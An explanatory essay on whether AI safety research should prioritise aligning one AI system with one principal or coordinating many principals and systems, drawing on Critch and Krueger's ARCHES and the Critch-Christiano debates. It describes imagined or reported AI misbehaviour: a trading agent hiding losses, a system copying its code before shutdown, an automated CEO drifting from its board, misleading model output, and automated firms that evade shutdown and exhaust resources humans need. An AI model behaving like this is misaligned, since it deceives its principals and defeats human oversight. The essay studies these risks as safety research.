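# Research on Many Principals and Many AI Systems, or on Aligning One AI with One Principal: Which Should Come First

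## One or many people, one or many AI systems: the four kinds of delegation

People and organisations are delegating more and more of their tasks and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Banks let software approve loans, shops let it set prices, and programmers let it write and test code. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts, and *alignment* is how far the system pursues what its principal wants. Much of the technical research on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe deals with the simplest kind of *delegation*, in which one principal uses one system. In 2020 Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the hardest dangers arise when many principals with conflicting aims each run their own systems, and that researchers who want to prevent human extinction should prepare for that situation now.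 Whether he was right affects how a small field should allocate its people and money.

Suppose Ruth is moving to a new city and asks an AI system to find her a flat. She is the principal. The system is well aligned if it looks for the flat she wants, and poorly aligned if it steers her towards landlords who pay its maker a commission. Alignment comes in degrees and does not guarantee a good result. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, distinguishes a system that tries to do what its principal wants from one that succeeds. An assistant that tries to find the right flat but misreads a clause in the lease is aligned only in the first sense.

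### Two counts, four kinds

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sorted delegation by the number of principals, whom they call "stakeholders," and the number of AI systems. Their label for each kind gives the number of principals first.

Ruth with her one assistant is a case of single/single delegation. If she uses one system to search listings, another to book viewings and a third to negotiate, the delegation is single/multi, and the negotiator might commit her to one flat while the booking system pays a deposit on another. If she plans to share with her friend Tom and they use one assistant, the delegation is multi/single. She wants a short journey to work and he wants a low rent, so the assistant has to choose. In the multi/multi case, Ruth's assistant deals with the landlords' systems and competes with other tenants' assistants.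 Suppose every tenant's assistant applies to every flat in the district within seconds of its listing, because that gives its own user the best chance. Landlords get more applications than they can handle and begin to charge a fee for each one. All the tenants end up worse off, even though no assistant has failed its user.

Let $\pi$ be a system's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, and let $U$ measure how good the outcome is for the principal. In the single/single case, the task is to find a $\pi$ that makes the expected value of $U$ large. This is hard because nobody can write $U$ down, so the system has to learn it from instructions, examples and corrections.

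The single/multi case still has one $U$, but it has several policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, and each system acts on its own observations. Critch and Krueger suggest a standard model for this, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which describes a team whose members share one reward, see different parts of the world and exchange limited information.

Ruth and Tom's shared assistant must find one policy, which they judge by two measures, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and usually no policy is best by both. One remedy, for which Critch and Krueger cite the economist John Harsanyi, is to maximise a weighted sum, $w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$. The weights set how much each person's wishes count, and the assistant can't find them by learning more about what Ruth and Tom want. Even when Ruth and Tom want the same thing, they may disagree about the facts and so expect different plans to achieve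 it.

With many principals and many systems, each principal wants a policy that raises their own $U_i$, but $U_i$ depends on everyone's policies: $U_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. The usual prediction is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no one gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be worse for every participant than another set of policies they could have agreed on. The flood of applications is such an equilibrium, because any tenant whose assistant held back would lose flats to the others.

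Critch and Krueger organised their paper around delegation instead of alignment because alignment has a fairly clear meaning only when there is one system and one person. It is much less clear what it means for a system to be aligned with several people who disagree, or whether a group of systems is aligned when each serves its own principal or only when their combined effect is good.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

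Critch and Krueger say that successful delegation depends on three human abilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command when the first two fail, for instance by shutting down, repairing or dismantling the system. Ruth comprehends her assistant if she can predict whether it would sign a lease without a viewing. She instructs it when she gives it a budget and a neighbourhood, and she controls it as long as she can cut off its access to her bank account. Shutting a system down is arguably another instruction, but Critch and Krueger treat it separately because it overrides all the others.

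Changing the number of people or systems affects all three abilities, but unevenly. Comprehension carries over easily from one principal to several who share a system, because an explanation that helps Ruth will mostly help Tom too. Critch and Krueger identify privacy as the exception, since people who oversee a system together may want to discuss switching it off without the system finding out. Comprehension gets much harder in the multi/multi case, where Ruth would like to understand the landlord's system and the landlord has good reason to keep its workings to himself.

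Critch and Krueger illustrate instruction with driverless cars. When two of them meet, there are at least four parties, the two cars and the two passengers. Each car has to protect its own passenger well enough to keep them as a customer, and it also has to respect the other car. With thousands more cars on the road, the manufacturers must also keep them from producing traffic jams that no passenger asked for. Even a perfectly clear instruction from one passenger to one car does not specify most of these requirements.

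Control raises unusual problems when there are several systems or several principals. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one system may be unsafe when a whole group follows it at once, much as a hospital can manage without one sick doctor but not without all of them on the same day. Shutting down only some of the systems can be even worse, as it would be if air traffic controllers stopped work while pilots kept flying. A system might also pass a copy of its code to another system before it shuts down. With several principals, somebody must decide who can order a shutdown, and Critch and Krueger describe both extremes, a shutdown that needs everyone's consent and one that any single overseer can order. In the multi/multi case, they add the danger that one principal will modify his own system in a way that breaks an arrangement the others rely on. For single/multi control, they could list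 problems but no research project that anyone was ready to start.

### Cases that are hard to count

Sorting a case into one of the four kinds can be hard because it requires counting the principals. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single principal if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but they leave open when that condition holds. The answer seems to depend on the task as much as on the institution. A housing company that tells a system to collect rents on the first of the month is one principal. But if its sales department tells the same system to fill flats quickly while its lawyers tell it to vet each applicant for six weeks, the system has two principals.

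Much depends on how loosely one reads the condition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, read it loosely in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that methods for aligning a system with a person can also align it with an organisation, so people can keep forming firms and governments as they do now, and those bodies will then use AI. On this view the multi/single problem becomes the old problem of running an organisation. But Critch and Krueger expect the creators of a very powerful system to fall out over its use because the stakes are higher. If they are right, a laboratory or a ministry may behave as one principal for years and stop doing so when its system becomes powerful enough for the number of principals to matter.

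Now suppose that Ruth and a rival applicant both rent assistants built on the same company's model. Critch and Krueger count systems by "operational separation". Units that are tightly integrated internally but connected to each other only by comparatively narrow channels are separate systems. Two running copies of one model therefore count as two, and Ruth and her rival are in a multi/multi situation. But unlike two independently built systems, the copies share their training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. They also both follow any rules the company built into the model, which makes the company something like a third principal.

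Shared origin may also help AI systems coordinate. Critch and Krueger discuss programs that account for running on many machines at once, and so weigh the effect of every copy making the same choice. An assistant built that way might not apply to every flat in the district, because it would consider the flood of applications if every copy did the same. Copies of one model could thus be easier to coordinate than rival models, or more prone to failing all together, and the taxonomy alone does not settle which.

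A chat service with millions of users can be single/single, multi/single or multi/multi, depending on how its conversations interact. If every conversation runs separately and nothing done in one affects another user, the service amounts to millions of single/single delegations. It becomes multi/single, one system with many principals, when one choice has to serve several users, such as when two clients want the only flat the service has to offer. Critch places research on fairness in machine learning under multi/single, along with computational social choice, the study of algorithms for combining many people's preferences into one decision. If the conversations run as separate systems whose actions conflict, the service is multi/multi.

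The last case is a letting agency that runs a hundred AI agents. As long as the agency acts as a single principal, this is single/multi delegation, however many agents it runs. Critch and Krueger warn that agents that coordinate badly could waste resources or pollute, while agents that coordinate unexpectedly well could gain enough power to bargain with states or large companies. They also warn against treating the group as one big agent, since that hides the work of dividing tasks and deciding how much freedom each unit should have. Once the agency's agents negotiate with another firm's, this becomes multi/multi delegation.

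Research areas can mislead in the same way as products, since work on many AI systems may have little to do with many people. In his post, Critch added two labels, zero/single and zero/multi, for research that involves no particular human principal. He put multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and reward in a shared environment, under zero/multi, and he expected it mainly to help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines.

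The kind of delegation depends on how many people have a claim on a decision and how many separate AI systems take part in it. One product can therefore fall under different kinds on the same afternoon, as the decisions change.

### What Critch and Krueger claimed, and what Critch added

ARCHES calls alignment the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent systems safely into society, since more complex interactions are unlikely to go well without it. Readers often credit the paper with arguing that multi/multi research should come first, but it does not make that argument. Critch and Krueger observed that technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had been mainly single/single, and they were sympathetic to the reason, which is that getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard in many domains. Of their 29 research directions, twelve fall under single/single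 delegation, eight under single/multi, five under multi/single and four under multi/multi. These counts slightly understate their interest in the later headings, because they filed each direction under the earliest one to which it contributes, but the distribution still does not suggest that they wanted to leave alignment behind.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* states in its preface that it does not argue for any ranking of the research directions, or that human extinction from AI is likely. Critch, who co-wrote it, explained the second omission in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He wanted people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 30 per cent to read the same paper without splitting over the number.

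Critch and Krueger made what they called a value judgement that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world urgently needs solutions. They described an optimistic view, on which people who have good single/single systems will coordinate their use by ordinary, non-technical means. The best evidence for it is the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. For a pessimistic view, they cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that arose from the trading algorithms of competing firms, and the First World War, in which weapons had advanced faster than the generals' ideas of how to use them. They declined to predict which view would prove right. They also warned that a breakthrough in single/single research can do harm if its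 products spread before anyone understands how they interact.

Critch made the argument about priority later, in a November 2020 post, and followed it in March 2021 with stories of how such failures might unfold. In the November post he calls alignment inadequate for existential safety, his term for preventing harms from AI on the scale of human extinction. He argues that companies cannot sell a powerful system that does not do what buyers want, so progress on alignment brings powerful systems to market sooner and leaves societies less time to agree on treaties governing them. Once on the market, these systems interact, and Critch believes that the existential risks most difficult to resolve arise from those interactions. He concludes that contributions to alignment are "generally unhelpful to existential safety", except for what researchers learn by making them. He made the same case in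 a passage of the interview that *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* reproduces, saying that a strong solution to single/single alignment is what lets the technology leave the laboratory, and that by then the time for multi-stakeholder work has run out.

Part of this depends on how companies decide to release a product, and Christiano challenged Critch on this point. Critch assumes that a firm releases a system once its reliability reaches some fixed level $X$. Better reliability research then leads to an earlier release, but the product is no more reliable when it comes out. Christiano thought it more plausible that firms trade qualities off against each other, releasing when, say, reliability plus speed passes a threshold $Y$. In that case the same research makes products both earlier and more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates such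 decisions so heavily that treating it as the only factor is roughly right.

Neither man offered data, and the answer probably varies by product. A hospital may insist on a fixed standard, while a maker of chat software can release a flawed product quickly. Christiano also made a simpler argument that does not depend on release dates, which is that better control over what AI systems try to do makes very capable systems less likely to competently do things no one wants. Critch's conclusion holds only if that benefit is small compared with the risks from interaction, and Christiano suspected that the whole disagreement came down to how large each of them estimated these effects to be.

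### The multiplicity thesis

Critch's argument assumes a world with many principals and many powerful systems, and Critch and Krueger gave a reason to expect one. They had in mind systems at or near *prepotence*, meaning systems that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. Their *multiplicity thesis* holds that soon after one principal can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will probably have incentives to seek a share of control over it, its creators or other institutions will have incentives to replicate its capabilities, or both. They describe four pathways by which this could happen.

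| Pathway | Where it leads | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders seek ownership or a share of control | Many principals, one system | A creator able to refuse governments, investors and rivals |
| The creators disagree about how to use the system | Many principals, one system | Binding agreement among them before the system works |
| The creators sell copies | Many principals, many systems | A choice to keep the system in-house |
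| Other research groups replicate the capability | Many principals, many systems | A lead too large to close, or a ban that holds |

As worded, the thesis is about incentives. It is hard to doubt that others will want a share of a system or a copy of it. The claim that they will get one goes further, and the last column of the table shows where it could fail.

In the opposing case, one developer or one system becomes dominant. This could happen if a leading developer's system does research better than people can and the developer uses it to widen the lead. If a system became prepotent before anyone else caught up, later rivals by definition could not stop it. Dominance could also be deliberate. Critch and Krueger themselves say that if relations among near-prepotent systems come to look too complex to make safe, researchers should press for policies that allow at most one very powerful system,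 or none. Some researchers hope to use an aligned system to police dangerous AI. Critch objects that this amounts to taking over the world in the name of safety, though Christiano answered that aligned systems could also help people negotiate and draft agreements, which is less alarming.

Dominance would remove only part of the problem. A single dominant system still leaves the first two pathways open, because everyone whose life it affects has a reason to want a say in it, and the people who built it may quarrel. The problem then becomes multi/single. A single dominant *developer* that rents its model to anyone leaves the third pathway open too, because customers' copies then compete on their behalf. Only a small, united group that keeps its system to itself and can hold off every outsider would bring the world back to single/single delegation, and that outcome would trouble most people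 for reasons that have little to do with research priorities.

The market of 2026 looks more like the thesis than like its rival, because AI models are now routinely sold and copied. Several American and Chinese companies sell general-purpose models to the same customers, and they rent copies to buyers that compete with each other. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and alter it.

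This is good evidence about current kinds of AI systems but weaker evidence about the systems for which Critch and Krueger framed the thesis. A developer with something close to a prepotent system might have strong reasons, commercial or protective, to stop selling it. While progress is steady, a six-month lead gives a developer a better product for half a year. But if its system could do several years' worth of its rivals' research in that time, the rivals might never catch up. A forecaster could learn a lot about the first situation from how often the lead has changed hands so far and how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones, but not much about the second. The expectation that many principals will have a claim on powerful AI is therefore better supported than the expectation that many independent developers will build it.

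### The premises of the priority argument

Set out in full, the case for moving research effort towards many principals and many systems needs five premises.

1. Many principals will have powerful AI systems, or at least a real claim on the use of one.
2. Aligning each system with its own principal is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Christiano's reply is that aligned systems can work for existing organisations and take part in existing institutions such as markets and democracies, so the premise requires that those institutions fail under the load.
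3. The work cannot wait until aligned AI systems are available to help with it.
4. The work is neglected, in the sense that it has received little adequate effort relative to what it needs. Critch scored research areas on roughly this measure in 2020, by his own judgement.
5. The work matters at the margin: the next researcher or the next grant would reduce expected loss, the probability of each bad outcome times its size, by more here than in single/single alignment.

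The first two establish that there is a problem, and the next two that it is urgent and has too few people working on it. Someone could accept all four and still assign the next researcher to alignment, if alignment failures account for much more of the expected loss or are easier to reduce.

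## Telling an alignment failure from a coordination failure

Finding out whether alignment failures or coordination failures cause greater losses requires knowing which losses to count under each. A loss is an *alignment failure* if it would not have happened had each AI system served its own principal perfectly. It is a *coordination failure* if it would not have happened had the principals or their systems reached and kept an agreement that each of them preferred.

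Some losses pass only one of these tests. If Ruth's assistant steers her towards landlords who pay its maker a commission, she needs a better assistant, and no deal with other tenants would help. The flood of applications would continue even with better assistants, and stopping it would take an agreement to apply less.

Many losses are both alignment failures and coordination failures. Suppose two rival brokers each release an AI trading agent a month early, skipping the last month of testing, because each fears coming second. One of the agents has learned to hide its losses, and its clients lose their savings. If that agent had served its broker perfectly, it would have reported the losses in time. The last month of testing would also have exposed the problem if the brokers had agreed to keep it. Either remedy alone would have prevented the whole loss, so 100 per cent of it can be attributed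 to each failure.

Epidemiologists face this problem when they measure a risk factor's importance by its attributable fraction, the share of a disease that would disappear if the risk factor did. A heart attack in someone with high blood pressure and high cholesterol can be counted in full toward the fractions for both. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that fractions calculated for one cause at a time usually sum to more than 100 per cent.

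A loss can also fail both tests. Suppose the trading agent would have ruined the clients however long the brokers tested it, and a price war between the brokers would have ruined them the same week. Neither repairing the agent nor ending the price war would have saved the clients on its own, so the tests rule out both causes, even though doing both would have saved them. So it is also worth testing whether both remedies together would have prevented the loss.

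The answers also depend on how broadly one defines "perfect service" and "agreement". In Levine's example from medicine, a researcher who counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could report that it accounts for 100 per cent of cases, but would have learned nothing about the causes. Similarly, an agreement among all governments never to build powerful AI would have prevented any catastrophe that such AI causes, so if that agreement counts, every AI catastrophe is a coordination failure. The alignment test also becomes too broad if a perfect servant is one that can talk any rival into a good deal. Christiano and Critch agreed that an aligned system does not automatically bargain well, so the definition is better without that skill. In what follows, perfect service means doing what is best for the principal given what everyone else does.

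### Two rivals who can be careful or fast

Suppose two rival firms, A and B, each have an AI agent that decides how to release products. Each agent can be careful and test the products fully, or it can be fast. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with firm A's first.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by going fast whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B is fast. The same holds for B. Two perfectly aligned agents therefore both go fast, and the firms get 2 in total when they could have gotten 6.

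Now suppose each agent also serves its firm imperfectly, delivering only 75 per cent of what its strategy should earn, perhaps because it wastes the rest. Both still go fast, and the total drops to 1.5, which is 4.5 less than the firms could have had.

How much of the 4.5 is due to alignment failure depends on which remedy comes first. If perfect alignment comes first, it raises the total from 1.5 to 2, a gain of 0.5, and an agreement to be careful then adds 4. If the agreement comes first, it raises the total from 1.5 to 4.5, a gain of 3, and perfect alignment then adds 1.5. The gains from using each remedy first add up to 3.5, which is less than 4.5, and the gains from using each second add up to 5.5, which is more.

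One solution is to average over the possible orders. The result is the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it over the simpler method of comparing the world with and without a contributor, which gives odd results when several parties contribute. Epidemiologists use the same idea. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, used a study covering 32 countries to estimate how much of the burden of stroke each of ten risk factors accounts for. Each factor's share depends on the order in which a calculation removes the factors, but the total for all ten does not.

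| Payoff each agent delivers | Order of remedies | Gain from alignment | Gain from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Alignment, then agreement | 0.5 | 4 |
| 75% | Agreement, then alignment | 1.5 | 3 |
| 75% | Average of both orders | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10% | Alignment, then agreement | 1.8 | 4 |
| 10% | Agreement, then alignment | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | Average of both orders | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Coordination accounts for most of the loss when agents deliver 75 per cent, and alignment does when they deliver 10 per cent. If $q$ is the fraction that each agent delivers, the average gain is $4(1-q)$ from alignment and $2+2q$ from agreement, and the two are equal when $q$ is one third. The rivalry is the same in the upper and lower halves of the table, but an agreement gains more when the agents are good, because going fast then loses more. Progress on alignment can therefore make coordination a larger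 part of the problem, in both absolute and relative terms, without any change in how well the rivals cooperate.

The example treats the two remedies as independent, but they may not be. In the stroke study, a better diet also lowers blood pressure. An agreement to be careful might likewise give both firms time to improve their agents. If it raised what each agent delivers from 75 to 90 per cent, the agreement alone would gain 3.9 instead of 3, and its average share would rise from 3.5 to 3.95.

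Levine reports a more basic objection from the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that when several forces produce an outcome together, dividing it among them is meaningless. Levine advises asking instead what a specific intervention would change. That suits a decision about research better than any average, since nobody chooses between remedies in a random order. If companies will improve alignment for commercial reasons anyway, as Critch expects, then alignment comes first, and an agreement is worth 4 in both halves of the table. But if well-aligned agents would work out the agreement themselves, as several of his critics expect, then perfect alignment alone raises the total from 1.5 to 6, and separate work on agreement adds nothing. The Shapley value cannot settle which expectation is right, because it only divides up a loss after somebody has decided what each remedy would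 do.

### A bound on what the principals lose

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, proved a general result about losses of this kind. They bounded the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have had, $\hat w_\star$, and the average payoff they get, $\hat w$:

$$\hat w_\star-\hat w \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i(1-A_i)\;+\;r\big[(w_0-w_\epsilon)+(1-C)(w_\star-w_0)\big]\;+\;R$$

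The first term grows as the agents' goals depart from their principals'. $A_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ ranks all outcomes as its principal does and 0 if it ranks them in reverse. $\hat m_i$ measures how much principal $i$ has at stake, $n$ is the number of principals, and $K$ is a constant. The bracket measures losses in the agents' own average payoff. Its first part is the loss from individual mistakes, which is the drop from $w_0$, the average in the worst equilibrium of faultless agents, to $w_\epsilon$, the average in the worst equilibrium with mistakes. Its second part is the loss from failing to cooperate. $C$ is 1 if the agents do as well together as their individual skill allows and 0 if they do no better than the worst equilibrium, and $w_\star$ is the best average they could reach. The factor $r$ converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units, and the remainder $R$ is zero if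 the same conversion rate fits every pair or if all the agents want the same thing. The theorem assumes that each principal has exactly one agent, that only the agents act, that they play once, and that the average payoff is the right measure of success, so one principal's gain can cancel another's ruin.

The bound is an upper limit on the loss, and its terms do not measure how much of the actual loss each factor caused. The 75 per cent in the example does not correspond to an $A_i$ of 0.75, because an agent that wastes a quarter of every payoff may still rank the outcomes exactly as its principal does, in which case its $A_i$ is 1.

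Sourbut and colleagues also proved that agents can be perfectly aligned and play faultlessly, yet lose almost everything their principals could have gained. In the two rivals' game, if the payoff when both are careful rises from 3 to 3.99 and the payoff when both are fast falls from 1 to 0.01, each agent still does better by going fast. It gets 4 instead of 3.99 if the other is careful, and 0.01 instead of 0 if the other is fast. Both therefore go fast, and each firm gets 0.01 when it could have had 3.99.

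In the simulations, the principals' payoff rose with each measure when the researchers held the others at 0.9. Alignment mattered more than skill. The researchers attributed this to how easy it is to coordinate in games with only about ten outcomes, so the finding may not hold in a large economy.

Diagnosing a real failure with these measures would require unusual access to the agents. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment far easier to estimate than skill, because skill can only be judged against results the agents did not produce. For example, an observer who sees the agents only when they act together cannot tell how well each would do alone. The method also requires the agents' own payoffs, which nobody can simply read off a present-day language model.

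Another gap is that the principals in these games do nothing, whereas in practice they write the instructions and may have reason to make them misleading. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) models principals who each choose what to tell their agent about their own wishes. By lying, a principal can gain at most the difference in payoff between what the agent does when told the truth and the best action any instruction could produce. A tenant whose assistant always offers 5 per cent above her stated limit will state a lower limit. If the assistant then loses her the flat, neither bad faith in the assistant nor a broken agreement explains the loss, though a better-aligned assistant would have given her no reason to lie.

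### Alignment as yes-or-no or as a degree

The alignment test compares what happened with perfect service, but no real system serves perfectly. In the comments on Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch and Christiano argued over how to describe systems that fall short. (A RAAP is a process, such as market competition, that continues whichever agents carry out its steps.) The post describes a "production web" of automated companies that gradually destroys what humans need to live. Christiano asked why the companies would do this if their systems were aligned with the shareholders. Critch replied that he was being asked to treat alignment as a yes-or-no property, when he meant a quantity that research can raise. He thought it unsafe to treat numbers close to 1 as 1. Raised to the millionth power, 1 is still 1, but 0.9999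 is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but thought the systems in the story were very badly aligned because they could have done something much better for their owners, knew it, and did not care. He and Critch disagreed most about an automated chief executive whose board finds its regular reviews too slow. Because rival boards are dropping their reviews, this board tells the system to act without waiting for one. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and carries on. Critch called the system highly aligned and blamed the boards' failure to reach an agreement with each other. Christiano thought that a system which keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard case of misalignment. One reader suggested that the answer depends on how much work a review takes. If a small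 team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, but if correcting it takes a large part of the effort of training it, the misalignment was serious.

By the two tests, the loss was both an alignment failure and a coordination failure. A system that cared about what the board wanted would have stayed on course without the reviews, and boards that had agreed to keep the reviews would have caught the drift. Which remedy is easier remains in dispute. Christiano expected repairing the system to be easier, and Critch expected companies to do much of that anyway.

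Both men accepted that a single number oversimplifies, and evidence from current systems supports them. According to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Anthropic's models rarely if ever tell direct and plainly deliberate lies, but their output on very hard tasks is often extremely misleading. A model that scores close to 1 for honesty on easy questions may score far lower on the work people most want to delegate.

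Critch's arithmetic applies only if 0.9999 stands for a quantity that should be multiplied repeatedly. Suppose an automated firm makes a million decisions a year, each with a 0.9999 chance of being sound. About 100 will be bad. Critch's tiny number is the chance that none is bad, but it is the firm's chance of survival only if a single bad decision is fatal and nobody can catch it in time. If each bad decision loses only what was staked on it, the losses add up instead of multiplying, and the firm loses about 0.01 per cent of its value. If a separate check catches all but one in ten thousand of the bad decisions, there is a 99 per cent chance that none gets through.

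The multiplication also assumes that each decision has the same chance of being sound however the earlier ones turned out. That may not hold for copies of one model. In the extreme case, there is a one in ten thousand chance of a single flaw that makes all million decisions unsound, and otherwise all of them are sound. The chance of a year with no unsound decisions is then 99.99 per cent.

Losses can also compound without any element of chance. If an agent trains a successor that keeps 99.99 per cent of what the owner cares about, and each successor does the same, about 37 per cent is left after ten thousand steps, provided nobody restores what was lost along the way. Critch acknowledged that someone might expect a sufficiently well-aligned system to correct itself towards perfect alignment, shrinking small errors, but he doubted that systems would start close enough for this to happen.

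Sourbut and colleagues proved that, however small a mistake each agent is allowed, there is a game in which faultless agents all get their best possible result but slightly fallible ones can get nearly the worst. They also proved that in games where slightly fallible play always stays close to some faultless equilibrium, the loss is at most proportional to the distance between the two. Losses are probably limited in this way in a housing market where assistants occasionally misread a listing, but probably not between two armies whose systems each answer an apparent attack within seconds.

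## Could AI systems that each serve their owner well still cause a catastrophe together?

Sourbut and colleagues proved that, in a simple enough game, AI systems that each serve their owner well can still cause a catastrophe together. But their agents play a single round, while companies and governments deal with each other for years, sign contracts and treaties, and have leaders who want to survive. The dispute is whether a rivalry between real organisations could end the same way, with a loss on the scale of human extinction.

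The argument that it could needs five premises.

1. Many companies and governments will run powerful AI systems that serve them well, though not perfectly.
2. Competition favours whoever gives their systems more speed and freedom, so those who hold back lose ground.
3. Each such step does a little damage to other people or to human control, and no company or government can prevent the damage by holding back alone.
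4. The rivals and their systems fail to reach an agreement to stop, or fail to keep it.
5. The damage adds up to a loss from which humanity cannot recover.

### The Production Web

Critch argued for these premises mainly through stories. The best known, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Software firms turn it into "management assistants", which study a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the assistants manage staff directly, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with each other because they close deals faster. Together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, they form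 a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

The web is hard to oppose because it floods the world with cheap goods. A regulator who wanted to break it up under competition law would have to show that consumers were worse off, and they aren't. The companies also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, no one can shut down the factories, because they are too well defended and too many people depend on them. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

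Critch retold the story with the steps in a different order. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and countries relax their rules to attract the companies, until stricter countries must follow or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated trading organisations strike deals with almost every large company within 150 days. In the second year, they build factories that build more factories, each producing five a day. Three of these organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth into sectors.

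All the versions end the same way, and Critch explains this by arguing that a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, drives each of them. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The walk is *robust* because if one friend wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. It is *agent-agnostic* because it does not matter who walks in front. Critch suggests that a process this stable probably contains a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects it when it goes off course. In the Production Web, the control loop is competition, which shrinks slow producers and expands fast ones, whoever they are.

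This is why Critch expects that fixing single agents will not be enough. If one company gets a perfectly aligned system that refuses to cut corners, its customers go to a faster rival, and the web grows without it. He points out that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one friend out of it. He would therefore also work on the structure, by lowering the pressure to produce and designing better rules for how companies deal with each other. He considers both kinds of work valuable and "arguably necessary". He does not think every RAAP is bad, and he welcomes a proposed one in which regulators would compete to find the best ways of controlling AI.

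The restaurant example shows that a process can survive a change in one agent. Whether alignment is enough to prevent a catastrophe depends on what happens when all the agents change, and the group would stop walking to the restaurant if everyone lost their appetite. If every company's system served shareholders who want to keep breathing, competition would still push the companies to produce, but it would not by itself explain why none of them acted on their shareholders' shared wish. That explanation has to come from the premise about failed agreements.

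### Whether the companies serve their shareholders

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the story described an ordinary alignment failure, because the management assistants do not pursue their owners' goals. Critch asked whether she was judging from the bad ending or from a particular decision that a system made. Christiano replied that each company's real objective in the story is an opaque network of parameters, which training has tuned for productive business practices. A company that served its shareholders would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing oxygen as the companies in the story put into securing electricity. He asked at which decision an aligned company would stop acting this way.

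Critch accepted that the companies were misaligned, though he would have called them "imperfectly aligned". He blamed the boards that stopped reviewing their automated chief executives, though each wished the others would continue. Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down. The systems reach agreements on simple goals, such as raising production, but not on goals that are harder to express, such as protecting human values. Critch thought companies would judge a system reliable enough to use once it kept them competitive, which is a much lower standard than being safe for everyone.

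On this account, the systems serve their owners fairly well at the start and badly at the end. The story supports the claim that competition can weaken alignment, but it does not show well-aligned systems causing a catastrophe. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and would not be very plausible if either were much better. Critch agreed, and so conceded that good enough alignment would prevent the Production Web. His remaining claim is that competition will keep alignment from becoming good enough.

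Another commenter defended the story by questioning what it means to serve shareholders. A company that maximises its share price can poison the town where its shareholders live. It can also ruin a rival in which they hold shares, as people with diversified savings usually do. An AI system that faithfully served such a company would hurt the company's owners, and work on the system would not fix this, because the fault is in the goal the company gave it.

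Another commenter proposed a small model in which nearly aligned systems ruin the world. Each of two systems gives nine-tenths of its weight to human values and one-tenth to controlling resources. Suppose either can seize 10 units of resources from the other by doing 1 unit of damage to human values. Each system values the resources at 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the damage at −0.9, so both go ahead. The seizures cancel out, but the 2 units of damage remain, leaving each system 1.8 worse off. If each could seize only 5 units, the gain would be 0.5, and neither would do it.

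The commenter gave two reasons to doubt his own example. A system that planned by predicting what its owner would approve of on reflection would not make the seizure, and a system too poor at bargaining to escape this trap would probably also be poor at acquiring resources. The first doubt disappears if the tenth part belongs to the owners. If two governments cared mostly about human welfare and a little about being ahead of each other, their systems could serve them perfectly and the calculation would still give the same result.

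### What it costs to keep human values

The argument also assumes that restraint is a severe competitive disadvantage. Critch worried that companies with no purpose beyond acquiring more resources would outcompete those that spend something on people. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. In his example, the economy as a whole saves 99 per cent of its income, while one owner saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. By the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, he said, her share of it will have fallen by about half.

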